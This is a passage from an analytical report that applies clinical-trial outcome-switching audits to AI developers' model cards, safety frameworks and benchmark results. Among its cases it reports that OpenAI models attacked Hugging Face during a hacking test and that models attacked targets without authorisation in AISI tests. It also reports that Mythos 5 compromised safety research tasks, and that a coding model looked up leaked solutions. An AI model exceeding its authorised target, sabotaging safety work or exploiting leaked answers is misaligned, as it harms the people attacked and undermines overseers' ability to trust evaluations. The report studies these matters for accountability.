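|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
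| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |

The *BMJ* published its two letters only online, and *The Lancet* took 150 days on average. Only the *BMJ* formally corrected a trial's outcomes.

Some of the editors' objections are weak. The *New England Journal* said it had no space for every secondary outcome, but its papers included 63 undeclared new ones. It also said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but this can take up to seven hours. *Annals* editors considered registry entries unreliable and preferred protocols, although none of their five trials had a public protocol from before the trial. They wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", but this does not answer Goldacre and colleagues, who only wanted authors to declare changes. *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols*,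 by Lewis, reported that *Annals* later began to require protocols for publication. The journal said it had planned this before the complaints.

Trial authors raised two better objections. In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 trial teams. One *BMJ* trial team had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years, and objected to having each time point counted as a separate outcome. Goldacre and colleagues counted 21 undeclared outcomes in that trial, which would be most of the 25 they found in the *BMJ*. CONSORT supports counting each time point separately, but this choice clearly affects the totals, much more than it affects the number of trials with a discrepancy.

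Investigators in a blood-pressure trial replied that they had finalized their analysis before anyone unblinded the data. CONSORT still required them to declare changes made after the trial began. But investigators who don't yet know which patients received which treatment can't easily choose outcomes that make the treatment look good, so a late plan gives some protection. AI developers usually have no such blind period because they can see a benchmark score as soon as the run finishes, so their plan would have to predate the first run.

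COMPare also did not measure whether the switches were biased towards making treatments look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review in which eight studies had examined this, and switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials.

### What could serve as the plan for an AI model

An audit of this kind needs a public plan with a reliable date, a report complete enough for a missing result to be informative, and a rule for what counts as a declared change. Trial registries supply the plan, with a date stamp and an archive of old versions that the investigators don't control, and many countries legally require investigators to register. For an AI model, an auditor has to choose among three weaker substitutes.

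A developer's safety framework, the policy document that sets its thresholds, is the closest equivalent to a protocol in purpose, but it usually has less detail. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes how one framework became less specific. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research ability as substantially accelerating progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. A later version refers only to "historical rates", with no number, though DeepMind announced that it had sharpened its capability levels. Developers also host these documents themselves, and Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with different text at the same address or under the same version label.

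The card for a developer's previous model lists tests the developer ran, often with denominators and settings. But running a test once is not a promise to run it again, and a new model may need different tests. Some cards do contain promises. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Opus 4.6 to match a commitment in the Opus 4.5 card, changing "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" to "all future frontier models". The word "frontier" could matter if a small, cheap model ever overtook Opus 4.5, because that model might not count as a frontier model. An auditor should keep a copy of each version of a card, since developers edit cards after publication. For example, Anthropic revised its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to explain that some of the welfare concerns applied to an earlier version of the safeguards.

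A benchmark's creators usually fix its items and scoring rules in a published protocol, without input from model developers. But developers don't have to run the benchmark, publish the result or follow the protocol. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, point out that developers who report the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings.

None of the three solves the problem of completeness. COMPare's team could call an outcome missing because the investigators had said they would measure it. Without such a statement, a test may be absent from a card because the developer ran it and disliked the result, or because the developer never ran it.

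### Undeclared changes to safety frameworks

Zhu's study is the nearest thing to COMPare in AI. It covers the safety frameworks of the 12 developers that published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Zhu broke successive versions into 710 commitments and traced what happened to each. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, threshold, strength, consequence, disclosure or responsible party. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn about the change.

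Developers had published such an account for eight of the pairs of versions that Zhu traced, and these pairs contained 392 material changes:

- The account identified 140 changes and the direction in which they went.
- It mentioned another 134 only vaguely, for example by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive.
- It left out 118 entirely.

The rate of silent change is therefore 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure and 64% if it does not. As in COMPare, the rate also depends on the unit counted, and it fell to 20% and 49% respectively when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments.

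These rates exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Those revisions contained 88 material changes. If we counted all of them as silent, the rates would rise to 43% and 71%.

About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. (The text gives a total of 306 and the table's rows add up to 307, but the percentage is the same.) Under the stricter definition, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu gives a p-value of 0.022 for this difference, but the calculation treats changes within one document as independent, which they probably are not. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 7% of the time, so the evidence that developers are quieter about weakenings is only suggestive.

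The coding is also less reliable than COMPare's. Claude models did the first pass and all the reliability checks, no person other than Zhu coded anything independently, and some of the documents were Anthropic's. Two of the checking models agreed only moderately with Zhu's final codes on whether a change was announced, vaguely mentioned or silent. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or vaguely mentioned, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%.

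Zhu does not infer intent. People who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and miss the individual commitments that changed with them. A redline, a marked-up comparison of the two texts, avoids this problem. Anthropic's published redline of versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows all five material changes. The two accompanying written summaries left two of the five unidentified.

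### From one release to the next

Benchmark tables have even higher turnover. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks mentioned in 11 developers' announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. They conclude that developers treat benchmarks less as standard measurements than as flexible material for a story of progress.

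This shows that outsiders can seldom follow one benchmark across developers, or even across one developer's models, but not that developers dropped benchmarks because the scores were bad. A benchmark first used in December was unlikely to appear again in 2025, and a test of one specialised skill may suit only one product. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, where developers may report benchmarks they didn't advertise.

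In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research centre Simula compares the whole June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. Its researchers found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about test questions that had leaked into training data. An auditor could find such an omission only by reading the older cards. The researchers still judged that Anthropic disclosed more about such leaks than OpenAI or Google did.

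Simula's other main complaint is that Anthropic's card played down a finding by placing it beneath a reassuring headline. AISI had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. COMPare would have counted that result as correctly reported, because comparing a plan with a report can show that a result is missing but not that it was given too little emphasis.

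A small audit can use the next card in the series, which Anthropic published in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The table compares the danger tests and judgements in its executive summary with those for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Test or judgement | Status in September | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests of computer attacks | Apparently kept | Results equal to or above those of Mythos 5 |
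| Harmful requests | Apparently kept | Mixed results compared with Mythos 5 |
| Automated audit of the model's behaviour | Apparently kept | Better than Mythos 5, slightly worse than Opus 5 |
| Simulated influence campaigns | Unclear | A score but no comparison with Mythos 5 |
| Block on finding flaws in source code | Relaxed for all users of Fable | The change itself |
| Risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model | Raised from "very low" to "low" | The change and a reason (recent incidents in cybersecurity tests) |

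"Apparently" is needed because Anthropic could have run the older model on a new test to get a comparison. The change in the last row went against the company's interest, and readers can confirm it from the July card for Claude Opus 5, which had described Fable 5's alignment risk as very low.

Both changes in the table are declared, as expected, because a reader of a summary sees only the changes that the developer chose to mention. Anthropic also varies the baseline, comparing Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 in some sentences, with Opus 5 in others and sometimes with "recent Claude models". A result can look like progress or decline depending on which baseline is used.

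Dropped tests are harder to find. The September card's contents list includes sections on updates to the risk argument but none on tests added or withdrawn since June, so an auditor would have to compare the two cards test by test. The capability benchmarks suggest this would be worthwhile. Anthropic's June results included SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond and version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In the September card, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond no longer have their own sections, and Terminal-Bench is at version 4.0.

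### Disclosed, justified and silent changes

A change is disclosed if readers can tell what changed and in which direction. It is justified if there is a good reason for it. Disclosure and justification are separate, since a developer can announce a change that had no good reason, or make a sensible change and tell nobody.

In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic disclosed and justified lowering the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 82.62% to 82.07%. It explained that an improved check had flagged 11 problems with unintended solutions, and that the model still solved five of them after the leaks were closed. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the scores correspond to 1,046 and 1,039 correct answers, a drop of seven. The explanation accounts for six, so one more answer may have changed during the review. This discrepancy is trivial, but readers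 can find it only because Anthropic gave both scores and the reason for the change.

OpenAI's changes of programming benchmark are a harder case. In February 2026 it stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then in July it withdrew that recommendation too. Both times it published an audit of the benchmark's faults. Under COMPare's rule neither change is outcome switching, and it is good to abandon a test with broken tasks. The worry is that developers choose which benchmarks to audit after seeing the scores, and they have more reason to look for faults in tasks their models fail than in tasks their models pass. A developer could reduce this worry by reporting scores on the old benchmark one last time beside those on its replacement. Other developers may also keep using a benchmark that one has dropped, as Anthropic did when it included a section on SWE-bench Pro in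 its September card.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, from February 2026, combines all three kinds of change in a single revision. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of a later Anthropic card, describes the new version as placing less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. Anthropic disclosed the main change and explained at length why it had loosened commitments that it had previously made regardless of what other companies did.

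Anthropic's account was less open about the details. Zhu counted 86 material changes in this revision, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment and only four strengthened one. The account left out 27 of these changes and mentioned another 31 only vaguely. For example, it didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions of the policy, but not for this one, which was the largest.

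Anthropic narrowed the definition of the novel-weapons threat in the Opus 4.8 card and called the change a clarification. If Mowshowitz is right that this made the threshold harder to reach, Zhu's scheme would class the change as partially announced, because Anthropic told readers that the definition had changed but not that the threshold was now harder to reach.

### Preregistering AI evaluations

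A developer could avoid most of these disputes by publishing its plan before it tests a model. Thomas and colleagues provide a preregistration template that a developer could adapt. In it, researchers state the exact prompts and settings, the formula for the result, the number of items and the version of the data set. They also state how they will treat unreadable answers and how many they will accept before abandoning a model. For a danger test, the developer should add the tools, the number of attempts and the score that would cross the threshold.

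Thomas and colleagues followed their own advice by registering their set-ups in March 2026 and then running them on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model to appear afterwards. Of the seven set-ups that had produced a false result on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 97%, so this is mild support at best.

Their protocol also relies on the fact that an outside researcher cannot tune an analysis to a model that does not exist yet. A developer can't offer the same assurance, because it is building that model and could train it to do well on the registered tests.

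The most obvious practical objection is that writing test plans could delay releases, which no company wants. Campsie and colleagues describe one week in September 2026 in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models. But successive cards repeat many tests, so a developer could reuse most of one model's plan for the next and mark the changes. Testers also need freedom to follow up a surprising danger. COMPare's rule allows this as long as the developer labels the additional test as unplanned.

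Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for tests of dangerous capabilities, since publishing a detailed plan might help attackers. The White House has decided not to publish its framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of new models. Semafor's *View* defends the decision partly by arguing that a government would want to keep offensive capabilities private anyway, but acknowledges the critics' point that nobody approves medicines by secret methods. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the US has published export-control thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

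A developer could do something similar by publishing its thresholds and depositing the sensitive parts of the plan with a government institute, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. But a developer could prepare several plans, publish a hash of each and later reveal only the most convenient one, so someone outside the company would have to make sure that each model had only one plan.

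The hardest objection to registering a list of tests is that the developer's own staff would know what to train for. They can do this already, since the developer chooses the tests, but a public commitment to particular benchmarks would give them more reason to. One remedy is to register only the type of task, the number of items and the scoring rule, and have an outside body write or select the items once training has finished. The developer could still train for the general skill, which is legitimate if the test is meant to measure that skill, but it could not train on the answers.

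## Documented discrepancies in developers' published results, 2023 to 2026

Goldacre and colleagues could estimate how often trial outcomes change because they checked every trial in five journals over a fixed period. Nobody has audited AI developers that way, so the known discrepancies are individual cases that somebody happened to notice. Nine cases from 2023 to 2026 have reasonably clear causes. In most of them, the problem was how the developer ran the test or which model it tested, while the published number was possible and plausible and may have been an accurate count.

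### How far apart honest scores can be

Two scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ a lot even when nobody is trying to mislead. Epoch AI examined each step of running a benchmark and either measured its effect on the score or collected other people's measurements.

| What changed | Benchmark and model | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature (how random the answers are) | GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss | 6 |
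| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | 11 |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | 15 |
| Interface for sending requests | SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's models | 3 |
| Interface for sending requests | tau-bench (customer-service tasks), a MiniMax model | 23 |
| Company hosting the model | GPQA Diamond, GLM-4.6 | about 40 |

The gap in the first row could be due to chance. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the difference between 74% and 80% is about 1.4 standard errors. The two interface figures come from the developers, who have an incentive to show that their own interface works best.

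The last row uses scores from The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Many companies host openly available models, and some do it badly. Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short, returned empty ones or rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. In this experiment, it retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, so part of the 40 points comes from unreliable service. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before reporting a score.

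One hosting fault did show in the scores. Amazon's service, when reached through an intermediary, never received the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed equally well at all three levels. Variance tests look for this kind of excessive agreement. Willison describes a similar fault at Microsoft, whose outdated software ignored the setting and ran every request at the medium level. Microsoft fixed it after people asked why its score was lower than other hosts'.

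A gap of 10 to 15 points between two testers is unremarkable on programming tasks and other work that needs a scaffold, unless we know that both testers used the same set-up. On a multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond, a gap that large needs more explanation, at least for recent models on a reliable host.

### Unequal settings

The oldest of the nine cases is Google's launch of Gemini in 2023. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Google used a majority vote over 32 attempts for Gemini but not for GPT-4 Turbo. Voting can raise a score considerably. If a model gets a question right in 60% of its attempts, and all its wrong attempts give the same answer, the majority of 32 attempts will be right about 87% of the time. Leech and colleagues also criticise Gemini's result on MMLU, where Google used a more elaborate kind of voting, as an example of how a developer can look fair while choosing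 the settings that suit its own model. xAI drew a similar complaint in 2025 over charts that included majority-vote scores for its Grok 3 model.

A second case has no confirmed cause. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with an error of 3 points either way, so the gap is more than three times the error. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but says it can't be more specific because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. This explanation is plausible, since prompts mattered more for earlier models than they do for today's reasoning models.

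The largest gap concerns GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%, next to 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The organisation behind the test had run Astra with two harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort:

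| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. The outlet admits that its launch coverage left this out.

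OpenAI disclosed the difference in a footnote, where it wrote that it had changed two settings to better match real-world use and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Any developer can use the same features. But OpenAI didn't mention in the footnote that the other models in the row had run without them, and it could probably have offered a fairer comparison. Five weeks earlier, it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which is about Sol. If the settings also tripled Sol's 7.8%, its score would be about 23%, still far below Astra's.

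Both of Astra's scores are useful. A buyer who will use OpenAI's full product may care more about the 99.9%, while someone comparing models needs the 62.7%. ARC Prize has decided to publish and label both kinds of result in future.

In ARC Prize's table, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning when run with the standard harness. An analyst searching the table for odd numbers would probably flag this result rather than the disputed figure of 99.9%, because it looks more like a typing error, even though it comes from the independent tester.

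### A different version of the model

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3. According to Fortune (2025), it solved "a shade over 25%" of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished maths problems on which models such as GPT-4 had scored below 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, and others reported that Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested the public model and got about 10%.

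Chance can't explain the 15-point difference. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, and on a test of that size the difference is about five standard errors. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing time or a different subset of the problems. Epoch AI had also used an updated version of the test.

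Candid.Technology quotes a reply from Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday usefulness, so its results could differ from the demonstration. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* offers some independent support, reporting that the released o3 also did significantly worse than the December preview on ARC Prize's tests.

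Business Ghana notes that OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched what Epoch AI later found. OpenAI therefore hadn't hidden the weaker result, but people remembered the 25% figure.

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI conceded that it had not been clear enough about this. The funding is a good reason to look closely at favourable results on the benchmark, but Epoch AI, which had received the money, published the unfavourable one.

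Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025, is a more contentious case because the company had entered a different version on Chatbot Arena from the one people could download. Meta denied reports that it had used an internal version to boost its scores artificially. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. The arena score may still have been accurate for the version Meta entered.

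Some of Meta's Llama 4 results have been disputed, but its GPQA Diamond score for Llama 4 Maverick was close to an independent result. Meta reported 69.8%, and Epoch AI got 67% in its own test, a difference of one standard error.

### Faults in the benchmark

IQuest-Coder, a fairly small programming model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, which tests how well models fix software bugs. A developer who posts as Xeophon discovered that the test environment apparently contained each project's complete history, including changes made after the bug report. The model had looked up existing solutions there. According to The Decoder, the score attracted a lot of attention before the flaw became known.

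Some BrowseComp questions have leaked onto the web together with their answers. In March 2026 Anthropic ran an improved check for models using these leaked answers and lowered four scores in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It disclosed how many answers it had disallowed, and BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a reader can check whether the new scores follow from the old ones.

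| Model and set-up | Original score | Corrected score | Answers lost, from the explanation | Answers lost, from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 3 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 6 | 7 |

Three of the four corrections match exactly, and the fourth is the one-answer discrepancy described in the last section. Anthropic had already lowered Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three more cases of what it called cheating.

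GRIM can confirm these corrections but could not have prompted them, because the original scores were also arithmetically possible. Only someone with the transcripts could see that the model had found leaked answers. The corrections are also slightly uneven, because Anthropic re-checked only the best-scoring configuration for single-agent runs. The other single-agent configurations may still include a few answers that the new check would disallow.

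### Labels and copied figures

Copying errors are easier to forgive, and most of the known ones are Anthropic's because it publishes changelogs. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic labeled figures in three sections "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The card also listed Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, as "max effort", which Anthropic later corrected to "high effort".

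Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview contained a quotation that actually came from Claude Opus 4.6, as well as out-of-date findings from an outside group, Eleos AI Research. Anthropic removed the quotation and updated the findings the next day. Mistakes like these can affect a safety judgement. For example, if two models have different safeguards and a chart names the wrong model, readers will draw conclusions about the wrong safeguards.

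OpenAI has also made open corrections, although the best example involves mathematical proofs rather than benchmark scores. In October 2026 it published 722 maths manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three a day later because a sign error had invalidated a central argument, and revised 14 others. Each withdrawn manuscript now carries a note about the gap in the proof. OpenAI handled changes to its benchmark table very differently when it launched Astra a month earlier.

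### A launch table that kept changing

OpenAI published its announcement of Astra on the afternoon of 3 September 2026, took it down and put it back up. The company told Forlini that it could not disclose the reason, but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that five metrics had changed. In a copy from 5 September, several of them had changed back.

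| Metric and model | First copy | Changed to | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| ExploitBench with recent software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
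| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

OpenAI replied that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the scaffold and the run. It described the changes as fixes that gave its best estimate of how the available models perform. It said the 11.5% figure for Sol on ExploitBench came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

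Outside experts disagreed about how suspicious this was. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because settings often change in the last days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", in which a developer re-runs a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test, which OpenAI lists among its alignment results. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is noise. The rates for Astra and Sol fell together, so OpenAI may have changed the grading or the set of items instead of re-running one model.

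Three of the five metrics moved in Astra's favour and two moved against it. That is about as even as five changes can be, so a simple count doesn't support The Next Web's view that the edits mostly favoured OpenAI. OpenAI later reversed the two largest favourable changes. The better criticism is that OpenAI changed figures without telling readers, when a short changelog would have answered most of the questions. Chen also wants companies to report what has changed in an assessment when they revise a score.

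The current edition of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, has 43 problems. By the GRIM test, Astra's 97.6%, Fable 5.1's 87.8% and Opus 5's 73.2% are all impossible in a single run over 43 problems. All three scores fit 41 problems, with 40, 36 and 30 correct. The chance that three arbitrary percentages would share a denominator of 43 or less is below 1 in 1,000.

The temporary scores also fit a set of 41 problems, except for Sol's 83.0%. Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% would be a drop from 36 correct answers to 32, a difference of only four problems. The closest possible score to Sol's is 34 out of 41, or 82.9%, so someone may have copied a score already rounded to 83% and added a zero. There could be an innocent reason for leaving out two problems, such as their having appeared in public, but OpenAI doesn't mention the omission in its table.

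Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score had also changed before publication. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, and the final post gave 99.9%. These are ARC Prize's results with the provider's harness at max and high effort, so OpenAI probably switched from the highest effort setting to the highest score. The post includes a disclaimer that its scores are the maximum at any effort. This is selection of the best of several results, but OpenAI declared it and it was worth only 1.3 points. (Forlini gives the published score as 99.99%, which is either a slip or another brief edit.)

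A blank cell elsewhere in the table could be a sign of selective reporting. OpenAI listed Astra's score of 67.0 on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, but gave no score for Fable 5.1, which leads that index with 70, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 only two days before Astra, so its score may not have been available yet. OpenAI also included Artificial Analysis's general index, on which Fable 5.1 beat Astra by 65.7 to 61.2, and a developer trying to hide its losses would have had more reason to omit that index.

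### Safety results that disagree

The most important conflict over Astra concerns its safety and doesn't involve a wrong number. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. It reported that Sol did so 48.2% of the time and Astra never did, and called Astra its most aligned model.

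In AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, the two models ranked in the opposite order, with Astra attacking without permission far more often than Sol. Both results can be correct, since a model may behave well in one test's situation and badly in the other's. A developer is also likely to have worked hardest on behaviour that had just embarrassed it. Someone who read only OpenAI's table would have no numerical reason to doubt the 0%, and could use the rule of three only to estimate how high the true rate could be on that one test.

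### Which checks would have worked

The table covers the nine cases where two figures for the same result conflicted, a comparison mixed different conditions, or a developer had to correct itself. It leaves out the disagreement with AISI because the two tests measured different things.

| Case | Main cause | How it came to light | Forensic check that would have flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini launch, 2023 | Unequal settings | Reading the stated settings | None |
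| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, 2024 | Probably different settings | Rerunning the test | None |
| o3 on FrontierMath, 2024–2025 | Different model version, perhaps also settings | Rerunning the test | None |
| Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, 2025 | Different model version, with selection among private versions | Comparing the entry with the released model | None |
| IQuest-Coder on SWE-bench | Fault in the test environment | Inspecting the environment | None |
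| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, 2026 | Leaked answers | Developer's own re-check | None |
| Labels and quotation in Anthropic's cards, 2026 | Copying errors | Developer's own corrections | Possibly a comparison of the figures with the text |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Unequal settings | Running the test with both harnesses | None |
| Astra's launch table, 2026 | Changed settings or repeated runs | Comparing archived copies | Comparison with earlier copies |

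Of the nine cases, a forensic check on the published numbers would certainly have flagged one and might have flagged another. GRIM, recomputed error bars, variance tests, digit tests and p-curve would have flagged none. People found three of the cases by rerunning a test and one by reading the developer's description of its settings. Reading OpenAI's footnote would also have been enough to find the ARC-AGI-3 problem.

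The statistical checks were more useful when there was a second number to compare. Standard errors show that the gaps for o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both unlikely to be due to chance. GRIM shows that Anthropic's corrections are almost exactly right and that a ten-point change in Fable 5.1's score came from four problems.

These nine cases include only discrepancies that somebody noticed and made public, so they are not a random sample. Famous models and public benchmarks get the most scrutiny, and large discrepancies attract more of it than small ones. Anthropic appears often partly because it lists its own mistakes, so judging developers by their number of corrections would penalise those that admit mistakes. Results that outsiders can't reproduce, such as most internal tests of dangerous capabilities, are unlikely to appear here.

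The same bias may make GRIM's record look worse than it is. Hardly anyone applies it to model cards, so an impossible percentage could go unnoticed in one for years.

A comparison of scores that nobody chose for being suspicious is better evidence of how common exaggeration is. Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond scores of eight leading models, each from a different developer, with scores from its own runs. None of the eight differed significantly, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. A third party endorsed by Mistral had produced the published score for that company's model. Developers had measured the other seven themselves, and six of those scores were higher than Epoch AI's. Across all seven, the developers' scores were higher by an average of 1.1 points. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, one time in eight.

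The test is lenient, however. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a developer could have exaggerated by about four to six points without producing a significant result. Both sides used the same 198 questions, so a paired comparison would have been more sensitive, but Epoch AI would have needed the developers' individual answers. GPQA Diamond is also a public benchmark that outsiders can easily rerun, so a developer would be more likely to be caught inflating a score on it than on an internal benchmark.

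## Screening model cards by software and language models

Checking one percentage with GRIM takes a few minutes, and a long system card can contain hundreds of scores. Psychologists have automated a similar job with statcheck, a free program that searches an article for test results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association. It recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, then compares it with the printed one.

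Suppose an article reports "t(28) = 1.90, p = .03". The usual two-sided p-value for those figures is 0.068, so statcheck would flag an error that makes a non-significant result look significant. But the test may have been one-sided, which gives a p-value of 0.034. Statcheck looks for phrases such as "one-tailed" to avoid this false alarm, but authors don't always include them.

Nuijten and colleagues (2016), in *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. About half of the articles that used significance tests contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and about one in eight contained an error that may have changed a conclusion. These serious errors were more common among p-values reported as significant, which suggests that authors are less likely to double-check mistakes in their favour.

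The psychologist Thomas Schmidt objected that statcheck cannot handle corrected p-values. It flags p-values that researchers have properly adjusted for multiple comparisons, because they no longer match the test statistic, but passes results that lack a needed correction. Nuijten and colleagues later compared statcheck with manual checks and found that, depending on the settings, it caught 85% to 100% of inconsistencies and correctly passed 96% to 100% of consistent results.

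In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, one of Nuijten's co-authors, posted automatic statcheck reports on about 50,000 articles to PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. He included articles in which the program found no errors. Some psychologists welcomed the reports, but the German Psychological Society objected, partly because false alarms could harm authors' reputations.

Model cards contain too few test statistics for statcheck. Screening them would require software that can find many kinds of numbers in ordinary text and tables, and language models are the obvious candidates.

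### How well language models find errors

Measurements of how accurately language models find errors in papers vary widely. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 known errors that had each led to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors (recall), and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the known ones (precision). Over eight attempts, models rarely found the same errors again.

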